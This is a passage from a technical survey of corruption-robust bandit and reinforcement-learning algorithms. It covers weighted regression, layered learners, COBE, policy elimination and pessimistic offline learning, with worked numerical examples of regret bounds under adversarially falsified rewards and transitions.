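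Weights based on features cannot protect against one huge random error in a well-explored direction. The algorithm therefore also limits each reward's influence with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small prediction errors and linear for large ones. It first divides the prediction error by a scale that grows with the uncertainty and with C. Where the loss is quadratic, this division has the same effect as a weight of order √d/(C · u), the weight in CW-OFUL.

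For a known C and noise of constant scale, the regret is of order

d · T^(1/p) + d · T^((2−p)/(2p)) · C.

At p = 2 this is d√T + dC. For p = 1.4 and a million rounds, both terms are about 19 times as large. Even without corruption, the first term grows faster with d than the known lower bound does.

An earlier method for noise with finite variance solves an optimisation problem over all past observations in each round, so it slows down as the run goes on. Tani and Futami's method updates its previous estimate using only the newest observation, so the computation per round does not grow. They tested both methods with ten features, 5,000 rounds and either no corruption or C = 100. With finite-variance noise, the two methods had similar regret, but the new one was several orders of magnitude faster. With infinite-variance noise, the older method's regret grew almost in proportion to T even on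 clean data, while the new method's regret grew more slowly than T.

If an adversary also chooses new clean rewards in every round, regression has no fixed parameter to estimate. Di and Gu still achieve d√T + dC against a strong adversary by using a bonus with follow-the-regularised-leader. This algorithm draws each action at random from a distribution that maximises the total estimated reward minus a penalty.

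The algorithm gives each action a radius that never shrinks, and builds the reward estimates so that one unit of corruption can change an action's estimate by at most three times that action's radius, whichever action the learner drew. Rarely played actions can have a large radius, but its value is available before the learner draws an action. Over the whole run, corruption can lower an action's total estimate by at most 3C times its final radius. The penalty contains a bonus proportional to the radius that cancels this error exactly, and a similar bonus for random errors. As in UCB, the bonus favours actions with the least reliable estimates, but it changes the actions' probabilities instead of ranking them. The bonus for corruption adds regret of order dC in total, up to logarithmic factors.

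### What the weights cost

The designer has to choose α before the run, but the right value depends on C. In practice, the designer picks a tolerance c̄ and sets α = √d/c̄, which gives a guarantee of d√T + dc̄. As with the enlarged bonus, the guarantee fails if C exceeds c̄. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) also assumes a known limit on the corruption, and suggests using an upper estimate that changes over time when no limit is known.

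Some recent results avoid this choice under extra conditions. When action sets follow a Markov chain, *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a bound of order d√T + d^1.5 C against a weak adversary, without requiring knowledge of C. Its corruption term is √d times that of CW-OFUL.

The weights also discount clean data, most heavily in unexplored directions, where the learner would otherwise learn the most from each record. Suppose the first 100 rewards in the example had been true. Ordinary regression would then have an uncertainty of 0.10 about an action of size 1. With weighting at α = 0.01, the same 100 records have a combined weight of only 1.25, and the uncertainty is still 0.67. The learner needs about 1,800 such records to reduce it to 0.10, and about 20,000 (2C² in general) before new records get full weight.

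## Learning when the amount of corruption is unknown

The enlarged bonus and the weighted regression both require an upper bound on the total corruption in advance, which designers rarely have. The simplest response is to guess a tolerance c̄ and accept the risk that it is too low. More complex algorithms run learners with different tolerances side by side and use the rewards to choose between them. Their advantage over a single guess depends mainly on whether the adversary sees the learner's action before corrupting the feedback.

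### One fixed tolerance

He and colleagues suggest setting c̄ = √T in CW-OFUL, their weighted regression method. The regret bound of d√T + dc̄ then stays at the clean rate for every C up to √T, even against a strong adversary. For larger C, they guarantee only that regret is at most of order T, which is true of any learner.

This tolerance becomes a smaller fraction of the run as the run gets longer. It is 1,000 units in a million rounds (0.1%) and 10,000 units in 100 million rounds (0.01%).

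Ye and colleagues prove the same kind of result for CR-OMLE, the model-based learner, where a strong adversary falsifies only transitions. With M candidate models and eluder dimension dim, the regret is of order

H√(T · dim · log M) + c̄H · dim

for C ≤ c̄, apart from a factor for how far the candidates' probabilities may differ from the true ones. Above c̄ there is again no useful guarantee. The two terms are equal at c̄ = √(T log M/dim), which is about 1,000 for a billion candidate models, dimension 20 and a million episodes. (A unit of corruption is a relative change in a transition probability here, so the number isn't comparable with the one for bandits.)

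Several algorithms from 2026 still take C as an input. Di and Gu assume the corruption budget is known. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) covers contextual bandits with general function classes. It uses C to set its exploration schedule and assumes the adversary chooses the corrupted rounds before the run. Tani and Futami prove separate bounds for known and unknown C.

### Layers of learners

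SuperVIsed.C, the main algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues for MDPs, runs about log₂ T learners, called layers, over T steps. Layer ℓ is meant to withstand 2^ℓ corrupted episodes, so a run of a million steps has 20 layers, with tolerances from 2 to about a million episodes. The adversary is weak because it sees the learner's randomised policy before each episode but not the random draws.

Each episode proceeds as follows:

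1. Starting with the most cautious layer and ending with layer 1, each layer computes its policy and tells the next layer which actions it may use.
2. Layer 1 takes control. Before every step, the algorithm may hand control to a more cautious layer. It moves from layer ℓ to layer n with probability 2^−(n−ℓ)/(2nH), and never moves back.
3. At the end, the algorithm adds the whole episode to the data of the layer that was last in control.

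With H = 10, layer 1 keeps control to the end in about 82% of episodes. A cautious layer ℓ receives an episode with probability below 2^−ℓ. If C = 100, layer 7 is the first whose tolerance, 128, covers the corruption, and it is used to correct the six layers below it. It receives fewer than 100/128 ≈ 0.8 corrupted episodes on average, and with high probability at most ln(16 · 7²/δ), which is about 11 for δ = 0.01.

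In a bandit, the algorithm could choose one learner per round. In an MDP, a cautious layer that always ran whole episodes would collect data only from the states its own policy reaches, and might never learn about the states a misled layer often visits. Taking over in the middle of an episode lets the cautious layer start from those states.

Each layer computes two upper bounds for every Q-value. The first uses only the layer's own episodes. Since few of them are corrupted, the bonus needs only a logarithmic term for corruption:

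2H √(2 ln(64SAHT³/δ) / N_own) + 2H² ln(16ℓ²/δ) / N_own.

The second bound uses the data of all layers. Sampling gives no protection here, so the bonus includes the full tolerance of the layer:

2H √(2 ln(64SAHT²/δ) / N_all) + 2^ℓ H² / N_all.

This bonus is nearly the same as the enlarged bonus for a known amount of corruption, with c̄ = 2^ℓ. The layer uses the lower of the two upper bounds, capped at H.

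An optimistic learner stops taking an action once the action's upper bound is low enough, without ever proving that the action is bad. The shared data matter because a layer that rarely has control would need a very long time to reach that point alone. Take S = 20, A = 5, H = 10 and a state-action pair with 100,000 visits in total, 780 of them in layer 7's own data. The bonus for layer 7's own data is above the cap of 10, so those data alone give no useful bound, while the bonus for the shared data is only about 0.7. The bonus for a layer's own data can be the smaller one for pairs that hardly any other layer visits. If all 10,000 visits to a pair are in layer 7's own data, the corruption term is about 0.2 in the bonus for its own data and 1.3 in the bonus for the shared data.

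Each layer also computes lower bounds, using the same Bellman updates but subtracting the bonus. In each state, a layer finds the action with the highest lower bound and rules out, for all layers below it, any action whose upper bound is less than that. Suppose layer 7 puts the value of one action between 0.6 and 0.9 and that of another between 0.2 and 0.5. Layers 1 to 6 then cannot take the second action, even if their own corrupted data make its value look high. This restriction lasts for one episode, after which layer 7 computes new bounds. If corruption makes a layer's bounds wrong, they can restrict only the layers below it, which are even less robust.

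Up to logarithms and powers of H, the regret is of order

C · min{√(SAT), GapComplexity} + S²AC + SAC².

The dependence on C is multiplicative because the layer that can correct the others rarely chooses the action. Roughly, each time layer 7 tests a doubtful action, the layers affected by corruption may take it C times. The corruption part of the shared bonus, which would add about SAC to the regret if C were known, also grows by a factor of C. With S = 20, A = 5 and T = 1,000,000, the three terms add up to 130,000 for C = 10. For C = 100, the first term alone is 1,000,000, as large as the loss from receiving no reward at all.

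A fixed tolerance of √(T/(SA)) does better than the layers in the worst case, but not on easy problems, where the gaps are large and the layers' leading term stops growing with √T. For the combination lock with a gap complexity of 4,400, the leading term for C = 10 is 44,000 for a run of any length, again ignoring logarithms and powers of H.

For linear MDPs, the regret is of order C√((d³ + dA)T) + C²√(dT). The second term multiplies C² by √T, so the bound is useful only while C is below about T^(1/4), or about 32 for a million steps.

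### Eliminating whole policies

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, removed the product of C and √T by treating every policy as an arm of a bandit. They measure corruption by its size and count false rewards, Cʳ, separately from false transitions, Cᵖ. (This Cʳ is unrelated to the root-mean-square measure of Wei and colleagues.)

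There are far too many policies to try one by one. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the number is 5²⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁰. But a recorded transition is useful for every policy that might take the same action in the same state. Their subroutine EstAll keeps a store of recorded transitions and goes through the policies in turn:

1. It simulates many episodes of the policy by drawing next states and rewards from the store, using each record at most once per policy.
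2. If too many simulations fail because the store has run out of records for some pair, it runs the policy in the real environment and adds the new records to the store.
3. Otherwise it moves on to the next policy without any real episodes.

Each time step 2 happens, the number of records for the missing pair roughly doubles, so it can happen only a logarithmic number of times for each pair. The number of real episodes therefore depends on the logarithm of the number of policies, which is 322 in the example.

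EstAll can also reveal corruption. It finishes within a known number of episodes if the transitions are mostly true, so if it takes longer, the false transitions must exceed a certain amount. The learner then throws the data away and starts again.

Chen, Du and Jamieson build two algorithms on this subroutine, for different adversaries. BARBAR-RL is for a weak adversary. Like BARBAR for bandits, it never eliminates anything for good and tests poor-looking policies less often. Apart from S, A, H and logarithms, its regret is of order

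min{√T, 1/Δ} + Cʳ + Cᵖ + Cᵖ(Cʳ + Cᵖ),

where Δ is the smallest gap between the best policy and an inferior one, and T counts episodes. If the adversary falsifies only rewards, the product disappears and the bound is additive. The product arises because the adversary can corrupt the transitions in one epoch without being noticed and then force restart after restart in the next. During all these restarts, the learner chooses policies by the false estimates.

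The second algorithm is for a strong adversary, against which choosing policies at random would give no protection. It eliminates policies permanently, but its confidence range is wide enough to keep the best policy as long as Cʳ + Cᵖ is at most of order √(HT). The regret is of order √T + (Cʳ + Cᵖ)². This is close to setting a fixed tolerance of √T, because once Cʳ + Cᵖ exceeds √T, its square exceeds T and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

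Neither algorithm is practical, because the computation goes through every policy even though the real episodes do not.

### Testing the tolerances: BASIC and COBE

Wei and colleagues list a few earlier regret bounds that stay meaningful for any C below T. One comes from an algorithm for environments that change over time, which treats corruption as a kind of change. Its regret is of order √T + C^(1/3)T^(2/3), or about 101,000 for a million episodes and C = 1,000. Wei and colleagues' own method reduces this to √T + C, or about 2,000, against a weak adversary that knows the history up to the previous episode.

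The method takes an existing learner for known corruption, such as UCBVI with an enlarged bonus, and runs several copies of it. All it needs is a regret bound of the form

Reg(N, θ) = √(β₁N) + β₂θ + β₃

after N episodes, valid as long as the corruption stays below the copy's tolerance θ. Copy i assumes that the total corruption in the run is at most 2ⁱ. The inner routine, BASIC, works with copies k, k + 1 and so on, up to one that assumes everything could be corrupted:

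1. In each episode, it draws copy i with probability αᵢ. Only that copy chooses the policy and learns from the outcome.
2. After each episode, it compares the rewards of every pair of copies.
3. If a more cautious copy has earned much more than a less cautious one, it stops.

The outer routine, COBE ("corruption-robustness through balancing and elimination"), then discards copy k and restarts BASIC with copy k + 1 as the least cautious copy. COBE starts with 2ᵏ near √T because a lower tolerance would not improve the worst-case rate.

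The probabilities are αᵢ = 2^(k−i−1) for i > k, which gives 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and copy k gets the rest, slightly more than 1/2. A copy that runs in a fraction αᵢ of the episodes is exposed to only about αᵢC of the corruption, so it needs to tolerate only about αᵢ · 2ⁱ, which is about 2^(k−1) for every copy. All copies therefore use practically the same bonus and differ only in how much corruption they are exposed to. Earlier methods of this type chose between learners deterministically, so each learner had to tolerate the full amount.

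The test compares copies i < j after t episodes. Write Rᵢ for the total reward of copy i so far and Nᵢ for its number of episodes. BASIC stops if

Rᵢ/αᵢ + Reg(Nᵢ, θᵢ)/αᵢ < Rⱼ/αⱼ − 8 · [ √(t log(T/δ)/αⱼ) + (log(T/δ) + θⱼ)/αⱼ ].

Dividing copy i's reward by αᵢ estimates what the copy would have earned by running all the time. The left side adds to this estimate the largest regret the copy can have if its tolerance is high enough. The right side is the estimate for copy j minus a margin for chance and corruption. If the left side is smaller, copy i has lost more than its guarantee allows, so the corruption must have exceeded 2ⁱ.

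For example, take the two arms with mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01. The copies are UCB learners with the enlarged bonus, so the earlier limit on pulls gives Reg(N, θ) ≈ √(110N) + 4θ. COBE then starts at k = 12, where 2ᵏ = 4,096, and each copy has a tolerance of about 2,950 after an allowance for random sampling. Suppose the adversary has misled copy 12, which earns 0.5 per round. Copy 13 is unharmed and earns 0.9 per round, apart from a loss of 7,000 while learning.

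| | After 500,000 rounds | After 600,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 12: reward divided by 1/2 | 250,000 | 300,000 |
| Allowed regret divided by 1/2 | 34,000 | 35,000 |
| **Left side** | **284,000** | **335,000** |
| Copy 13: reward divided by 1/4 | 422,000 | 512,000 |
| Margin | 144,000 | 148,000 |
| **Right side** | **278,000** | **364,000** |

After 500,000 rounds the left side is still slightly larger, so BASIC continues. It stops after about 516,000 rounds, and COBE restarts without copy 12 and with twice the tolerance. By then copy 12 has added about 100,000 to the regret. Ordinary UCB could lose 400,000 over the whole run, so COBE helps, but these constants are large for a run of only a million rounds.

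The proof that the regret is of order √T + C has two parts. As long as C is at most 2ᵏ, the test stays silent with high probability, and every copy keeps its own guarantee. If C is larger, some copy i⋆ with 2^i⋆ between C and 2C still has a high enough tolerance. Until the test stops the routine, no other copy can fall far behind this one, so the total regret is at most about the regret of copy i⋆ divided by its probability:

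- The corruption part, θ/α, is about 2^i⋆, which is at most 2C.
- The random part, √(T/α), is about √(T · 2^i⋆/2ᵏ). Since 2ᵏ is at least about √T, this is at most about √(√T · 2C), the geometric mean of √T and 2C, and therefore no more than the larger of the two.

The algorithm restarts at most about log T times, which adds only a logarithmic factor to the bound. For tabular MDPs, the bound is of order √(SAT) + S²A + SAC, up to powers of H. With S = 20, A = 5, a million episodes and C = 1,000, this expression equals 112,000. A learner that knew C would have the same bound.

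COBE can use other learners as copies. With Wei and colleagues' least-squares learners for linear problems, the corruption term is their root-mean-square measure, which can be as large as √(CT). He and colleagues point out that copies of CW-OFUL give d√T + dC for linear contextual bandits, where C must now be the weak measure.

Because COBE starts with a tolerance of about √T, its regret is of that order even on an easy problem with clean data. An extended version, G-COBE, improves the bound to min{√T, 1/Δ} + C, where Δ is the lead of the best policy over the second best. G-COBE first runs BASIC and picks as its candidate the policy that the least cautious copy used most. It then plays the candidate most of the time and occasionally runs a second learner that can use any other policy. If the candidate's lead turns out to be too small, G-COBE returns to BASIC with a higher k, and once 2ᵏ reaches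 about √T it switches to plain COBE. If two policies tie for best, Δ is zero and the bound is √T + C again.

*Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) tests a related method, Shared-Grid, in simulations where actions use up a limited resource. Shared-Grid uses a grid of possible corruption levels and one shared history. Over 80,000 rounds, corruption of 4,000 raised its relative regret by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for a learner without protection. However, Shared-Grid's protection visibly increased regret on clean data, so the experiment suggests that the method is less sensitive to corruption, but not that it has lower regret overall.

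### Why a strong adversary changes the answer

COBE's bound of √T + C is compatible with the theorem that an adversary can mislead a learner with total corruption on the order of its clean regret R, because the theorem assumes a strong adversary, which COBE's bound does not cover. The two results would conflict if they applied to the same adversary. In the version by Bogunovic and colleagues, C = 2R is enough to mislead the learner for any R up to T/16. A learner with R near √T can therefore be misled at C near √T, where COBE's regret bound is still of order √T.

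A learner with low regret on uncorrupted data can have high regret under a small amount of corruption, as a pair of two-arm problems shows. In both, the first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The second arm gives 0 in problem A and 1 in problem B. A learner with regret of at most R in problem A pulls the second arm at most 2R times. In problem B, a strong adversary changes the reward from 1 to 0 after each pull of the second arm. The learner then sees exactly what it would see in problem A, so it again pulls the second arm at most 2R times, and the total corruption is at most 2R. With R = 2,000 and a million rounds, 4,000 units of corruption cause a regret of at least 498,000.

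A weak adversary must decide whether to corrupt a reward before it sees which arm is pulled, so this attack takes a lot of corruption against COBE. In the earlier example, COBE draws its most cautious copy only once in 512 rounds. When that copy is due to try the second arm, the adversary has to falsify the arm's reward for about 512 rounds to put one false record in the copy's data.

The theorem also implies that in any regret bound of the form √T + f(C) against a strong adversary, f(C) must be of order T when C is of order √T. At that level of corruption, f(C) must therefore be at least of order C², up to logarithms. This is why the bounds for strong adversaries, including the one for permanent policy elimination, contain a quadratic term.

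The version of robust phased elimination that Bogunovic and colleagues designed for an unknown C has such a term because it lowers its tolerance over time. The tolerance starts near √T and later halves with every epoch. Once it is below C, the adversary can make the learner drop the best action. The damage is limited, though, because an action that survives in its place is worse by at most about C/m, where m is the length of the epoch. By then only about log₂ C epochs remain, with at most about Cm rounds in total, so the extra loss is of order (C/m) · Cm = C². (This leaves out factors of d and logarithms.)

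He and colleagues extend the impossibility result to d dimensions. If the adversary is strong, any learner whose regret on clean data is at most R has regret of order T on some problem with corruption of order R/d. For d = 20 and T = 1,000,000, a learner with the best clean rate, a regret of 20,000, can therefore withstand about 1,000 units of corruption. Withstanding 10,000 units requires a clean regret of about 200,000. CW-OFUL with the fixed tolerance c̄ = R/d achieves this trade-off up to logarithmic and constant factors, so layers or tests cannot improve on a well-chosen constant tolerance by more than those factors against a strong adversary.

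The following table compares the guarantees for T = 1,000,000, with everything except C and T set to 1. "None" means the bound is at least T. The methods count corruption in different units, so the table shows only how the bounds grow.

| Method | Adversary | Bound | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-OFUL with c̄ = √T | strong | √T + c̄ if C ≤ c̄ | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | none |
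| Permanent policy elimination | strong | √T + C² | 1,100 | 11,000 | none | none |
| SuperVIsed.C | weak | C√T + C² | 10,100 | 110,000 | none | none |
| BARBAR-RL | weak | √T + C + C² | 1,110 | 11,100 | none | none |
| COBE | weak | √T + C | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

Not knowing C can also matter when clean regret is much lower than √T. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) studies a seller who posts a price in each round. It proves that without knowledge of C, no algorithm, even a randomised one, can guarantee regret of order C + log T with probability at least 1 − 1/T. In the proof, the seller can distinguish two situations only by posting prices above 1/2, and in one of them each such price adds 1/2 to the regret. A seller with regret that low tries these prices so rarely that corruption can hide the difference. The bound for G-COBE doesn't conflict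 with this result, because it leaves out powers of log T.

### Randomised policies without an enlarged bonus

If the adversary can falsify only rewards, the learner doesn't need a tolerance. "Best-of-both-worlds" algorithms have low regret both when rewards come from a fixed distribution and when an adversary chooses them all, without being told which is the case. They draw actions or policies at random, favouring those with high estimated rewards, and use a penalty to keep the probabilities from concentrating too soon. The same algorithms also handle partial corruption, which lies between these two cases.

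Wei and colleagues report such a result by Jin, Huang and Luo (2021) for tabular MDPs with unknown transitions. If G is the gap complexity, the regret on the corrupted rewards is of order

min{G + √(GC), √T}.

The bound is at most of order √T, even if the adversary falsifies every reward. If regret is measured on the nominal MDP instead, it is of order min{G, √T} + C. When the gaps are large, this is better than G-COBE's bound, because G is at most 1/Δ and can be much smaller.

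The result does not carry over to false transitions, for which no algorithm can keep regret near √T at every level of corruption.

Policy gradient methods also keep a randomised policy, but after each batch of data they shift its probabilities slightly towards actions that did better than average. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* analyses such a method, called SAMBA, for separate arms. Its step size must be below Δ/(r⋆ − Δ), where Δ is the gap. For arms with means of 0.9 and 0.5, the limit is 0.8. The designer therefore needs to know a lower bound on the gap to set the step size.

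Wei and colleagues describe a method for MDPs with linear features from the 2021 paper *Robust policy gradient against strong data corruption*, by Xuezhou Zhang and three co-authors. It combines natural policy gradient with robust statistical estimators and has regret of order √((1 + C)T), even if the adversary falsifies transitions. For a million episodes and C = 10,000, this is about 100,000, or 0.1 per episode. COBE's bound is about a tenth of that in the tabular case, but its additive version for linear MDPs relies on a learner that is too slow to run.

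In return, the method needs data that already cover the important parts of the problem. Specifically, it needs a bounded "relative condition number", which compares how much the best policy uses each feature direction with how well the exploratory data cover it. For uniformly random actions in the combination lock with 4 actions and 10 steps, this ratio is about a million. Without a bonus to direct exploration, the learner depends on someone supplying a policy that already gets through most of the lock.

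## Pessimism: learning from a fixed, corrupted dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must produce a policy from a fixed dataset that somebody else collected, without further trials. A hospital, for example, has years of treatment records but cannot let a program try out treatments on patients. A bonus for actions with few records would do harm because the learner could never collect the data to correct a wrong guess. Offline learners therefore usually subtract the bonus instead of adding it.

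### The sign of the bonus

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a dataset has 10,000 records of an action whose true mean reward is 0.6 and two records of an action whose true mean is 0.3. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses a confidence interval that extends √(2 log(k/δ)/N) on either side of the sample mean, where k is the number of actions and N is the number of records of the action. With δ = 0.01, this distance is 0.03 for the common action and 2.3 for the rare one. An optimistic learner compares the upper ends of the intervals and picks the rare action, whatever its two recorded rewards were. If it were learning online, it would collect more rewards from that action and then drop it. Offline, the policy is used without further learning and loses an average of 0.3 per decision. A pessimistic learner compares the lower ends,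 which are about 0.57 for the common action and at most −1.3 for the rare one, and picks the common action.

Picking the action with the highest average reward, without a bonus, is also unsafe. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) explain why in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, using a bandit in which some actions have few records. Suppose one action has a mean reward of 0.5 and 10,000 records, while 99 others each have a mean of 0 and a single record with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The highest of the 99 single rewards is about 2.5 on average, so the learner almost certainly picks an action with a mean of 0. Each average is correct in expectation, but picking the highest favours actions whose errors happen to be large and positive.

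Pessimism is just as unsuitable for a learner that can still explore. Suppose a pessimistic online learner pulls two arms with means of 0.9 and 0.5 once each, and an adversary changes the better arm's reward to 0. The lower end of that arm's interval is then −3.26. If the other arm's first reward was above 0, its lower end is higher and stays higher, because its interval shrinks with every pull. The learner never tries the better arm again and loses about 400,000 in reward over a million rounds. A single false reward can cause this loss, whereas it takes about 110 to do the same to UCB. Widening the intervals to allow for corruption makes the problem worse, because it reduces the lower end most for the arm that is rarely tried.

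### The pessimistic Bellman update

In an MDP, the pessimistic Bellman update is

Q̲(x,a) = r̂(x,a) + p̂(x,a) · V̲ − b(x,a),

where V̲ is the pessimistic value at the next step. The learner limits the result to the range of possible values and takes the action with the largest Q̲. As Jin and colleagues point out, this is the update of an optimistic learner with the sign of the bonus reversed.

A bandit shows most easily what the learner gains. Let â be the action with the highest lower end and a any other action. If the intervals are valid,

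r(â) ≥ r̄(â) − b(â) ≥ r̄(a) − b(a) ≥ r(a) − 2b(a).

The loss compared with a is therefore at most 2b(a), which depends only on the amount of data about a. For an optimistic learner, a similar argument gives a bound of 2b(â). That is fine online, where every pull of â shrinks b(â), but offline b(â) can be huge.

The argument for an MDP has the same structure. Let π̂ be the learner's policy and π the policy to compare it with.

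1. If b covers the estimation error, Q̲ is never above the true Bellman update of V̲. Working backwards from the last step, V̲ is therefore at most the true value of π̂.
2. Q̲ is below the true update by at most 2b. Along an episode of π, these shortfalls add up to at most the sum of 2b over the pairs that π visits.
3. So V(π) − V(π̂) is at most twice the expected sum of b along an episode of π.

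With H = 10 and b = 0.02 at every pair that π visits, the loss is at most 0.4, even if the dataset has no records of any other pair. Jin and colleagues take π to be the best policy and prove that for linear MDPs no learner can improve on their bound by more than factors of d and H. Zhang and colleagues let π be any policy, so the learner does about as well as the best policy that the dataset covers.

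Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, trace this advantage to an asymmetry between overestimates and underestimates. A single badly overestimated policy can mislead a learner that takes its estimates at face value, so such a learner needs data about every policy. Underestimates do serious harm only if they affect all the good policies. Most tasks have far more bad policies than good ones and too little data to evaluate them all, so the policy with the largest overestimate is likely to be bad.

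Results on corrupted datasets use two measures of coverage. Full coverage means that ξ, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ, is above zero. The relative condition number κ measures coverage only for the policy π. In the tabular case, κ is the largest ratio between how often π visits a state-action pair and that pair's share of the records. If π spends 20% of its steps at a pair that has 1% of the records, κ is at least 20.

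### A loss that more data cannot remove

On clean data, the loss shrinks as the dataset grows. If a fraction ε of the records is false, part of the loss remains however large the dataset is. Zhang and colleagues prove that in linear MDPs this part is of order dHε in the worst case, for every learner and every way of collecting the data.

The proof uses a table with SA = d state-action pairs. At least one pair must have at most a fraction 1/(SA) of the records, and the adversary concentrates its corruption there. With 100 pairs, 100,000 records and ε = 0.001, the adversary can falsify 100 records, which is 10% of the data for a pair with 1,000 records.

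In one problem, only one action ever gives a reward, which is 1 with probability 0.05. In another, the pair with 1,000 records also gives a reward of 1, with probability 0.1. About half the time, that pair has at most 100 positive rewards in the dataset, and the adversary can make the two datasets look the same by changing those rewards to 0. Whichever action the learner then prefers, it loses an expected 0.05 per step in one of the two problems, for at least about half of the episode.

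In this argument, the adversary only has to falsify rewards, and it doesn't have to inspect individual records. In many other problems, such as estimating the mean of a distribution in d dimensions, the error of robust methods does not grow with d. Here the records are divided among d separate estimates, and the adversary can concentrate all its corruption on one of them. If d is 1/ε or more, the learner has no useful guarantee in the worst case.

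### How ε enters the penalty

Zhang and colleagues propose a robust version of least-squares value iteration. The algorithm splits the dataset at random into H parts, one for each step, and replaces the ordinary regression at each step with one that resists outliers. It then subtracts a penalty and takes the best action.

With full coverage, the penalty can be zero. The loss that remains for large datasets is then of order H³ε/ξ. Since ξ is at most 1/d, this is at best dH³ε, which matches the lower bound except for a factor of H². The algorithm does not need ξ, and it needs ε only if the regression method does.

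Without full coverage, the learner needs a penalty that also covers the false records. Apart from factors of d, Zhang and colleagues add a term of

H√ε · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

where Λ is the average of φφᵀ plus a small multiple of the identity. The enlarged bonus of Lykouris and colleagues, divided by the number of records in the same way, would be Hε · ‖Λ⁻¹φ‖. In a table, a pair with share ν of the records gets H√(ε/ν) from the new formula and Hε/ν from the old one. For ε = 0.0001 and ν = 0.04, these are 0.05H and 0.0025H, so the old formula is much better.

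For linear features, the new formula gives the smaller penalty when some direction has little data. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the features in some direction typically have length 0.01, so that Λ has an eigenvalue of about 0.0001. For a typical record in that direction, the old formula gives a penalty of H, as large as the entire possible reward, while the new one gives 0.1H. In a simulation with three features and a million records, Zhang and colleagues found that the old formula was close to the largest possible error under good coverage but grew rapidly as coverage got worse. The new formula was looser under good coverage but stayed bounded. They also note that the new formula would let the layered online algorithm for linear MDPs withstand about √T corrupted episodes instead of T^(1/4).

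The guarantee with the new penalty is of order H²d√(κε), plus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. The square root makes it much weaker than the bound for full coverage. At ε = 0.0001, for example, √ε is 100 times as large as ε. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a better penalty could remove the square root.

### One dataset, two best actions

The penalty contains ε, so the designer has to know it or at least an upper limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that no other method can avoid this without full coverage. Their argument uses a bandit with a rare action and a common one. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 records of the rare action, all with a reward of 1, and 99,000 records of the common action, with an average reward of 0.5. Two explanations fit these data equally well:

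- The data are clean, and the rare action always pays 1.
- The rare action always pays 0, and an adversary rewrote all of its records, which make up 1% of the dataset.

A learner whose loss on clean data goes to zero as the dataset grows must pick the rare action. If an adversary did corrupt the data, the learner loses 0.5 with every decision, even though the best action has 99% of the records. The same construction works for any ε up to 1/2 if the rare action's share of the records is ε. This loss therefore doesn't shrink with ε, unlike the unavoidable loss of order dHε.

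The value of ε determines which mistake the learner risks, but knowing it does not reveal which explanation is true. A learner set to ε = 0 picks the rare action. A learner set to ε = 0.01 must allow that all 1,000 records of the rare action could be false, so that action's lower bound is 0, against about 0.49 for the common action. It therefore picks the common action, and loses 0.5 if the data were clean. Its guarantee permits this loss because κ is 100 for a policy that always takes the rare action.

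With full coverage, every action has a share of at least ξ, so the loss in this construction is at most ε/(2ξ). This is of no higher order than the loss the guarantee already allows, so the learner does not need to know ε.

Online, the learner can collect more data about the rare action. If it pulls each action 50,000 times in 100,000 rounds, 1,000 false rewards can shift either average by at most 0.02. An action that always pays 0 then appears to pay at most 0.02, so the learner can tell that it is worse without an estimate of ε. Sampling this evenly leads to high regret, but a strong adversary can use the same trick on a learner that keeps its regret low. In an MDP such as the combination lock, sampling actions evenly may not reach the state-action pairs that matter.

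### Weights for a whole dataset

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) adapt the uncertainty weights from online learning to fixed datasets. They measure corruption by ζ, the total size of the shifts in the Bellman updates over n episodes and H steps. Their adversary acts during data collection, so a false next state also changes the rest of the episode.

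In online learning, a record's weight depends only on earlier records, so the learner can compute the weights in order. In a fixed dataset, each weight depends on all the others, so Ye and colleagues compute them iteratively. They start with full weights, then repeatedly compute every record's uncertainty and set its weight to min{1, α/uncertainty}, stopping when no weight changes by more than a factor of two.

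In a table with λ = 1 and α = 0.01, a pair with 20,000 records has an uncertainty of 0.007, so its records keep full weight. For a pair with 100 records, the weight falls from 1 to 0.10, then to 0.033 and 0.021, where the iteration stops. Continuing would lower it to 0.016, but the proof works with the approximate values. The weights can only fall, because lower weights mean higher uncertainty.

The learner then runs pessimistic value iteration with weighted regressions. For linear MDPs in which the total reward of an episode is at most 1, the loss is of order

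H√(d³/n) + dζ/n.

With d = 10, a million episodes and ζ = 1,000, the corruption term is 0.01. Ye and colleagues prove that no learner, even one that knows ζ, can improve the order of this term.

However, this result assumes that the smallest eigenvalue is of order 1/d, which is the best possible full coverage. In that case, the robust regression of Zhang and colleagues already achieves a loss proportional to ε without a penalty. The weights are more useful for nonlinear functions, to which the theory of Ye and colleagues also applies. When ζ is unknown, they suggest an α of order 1/√n, which keeps the clean rate for ζ up to order √n, but they leave adapting to ζ as an open problem.

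### Many features, few of them relevant

All of these bounds become useless if there are more features than records. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, but the learner doesn't know which. With full coverage and a large dataset, value iteration with sparse robust regression has a loss of order H³s√ε/ξ, which contains no power of d.

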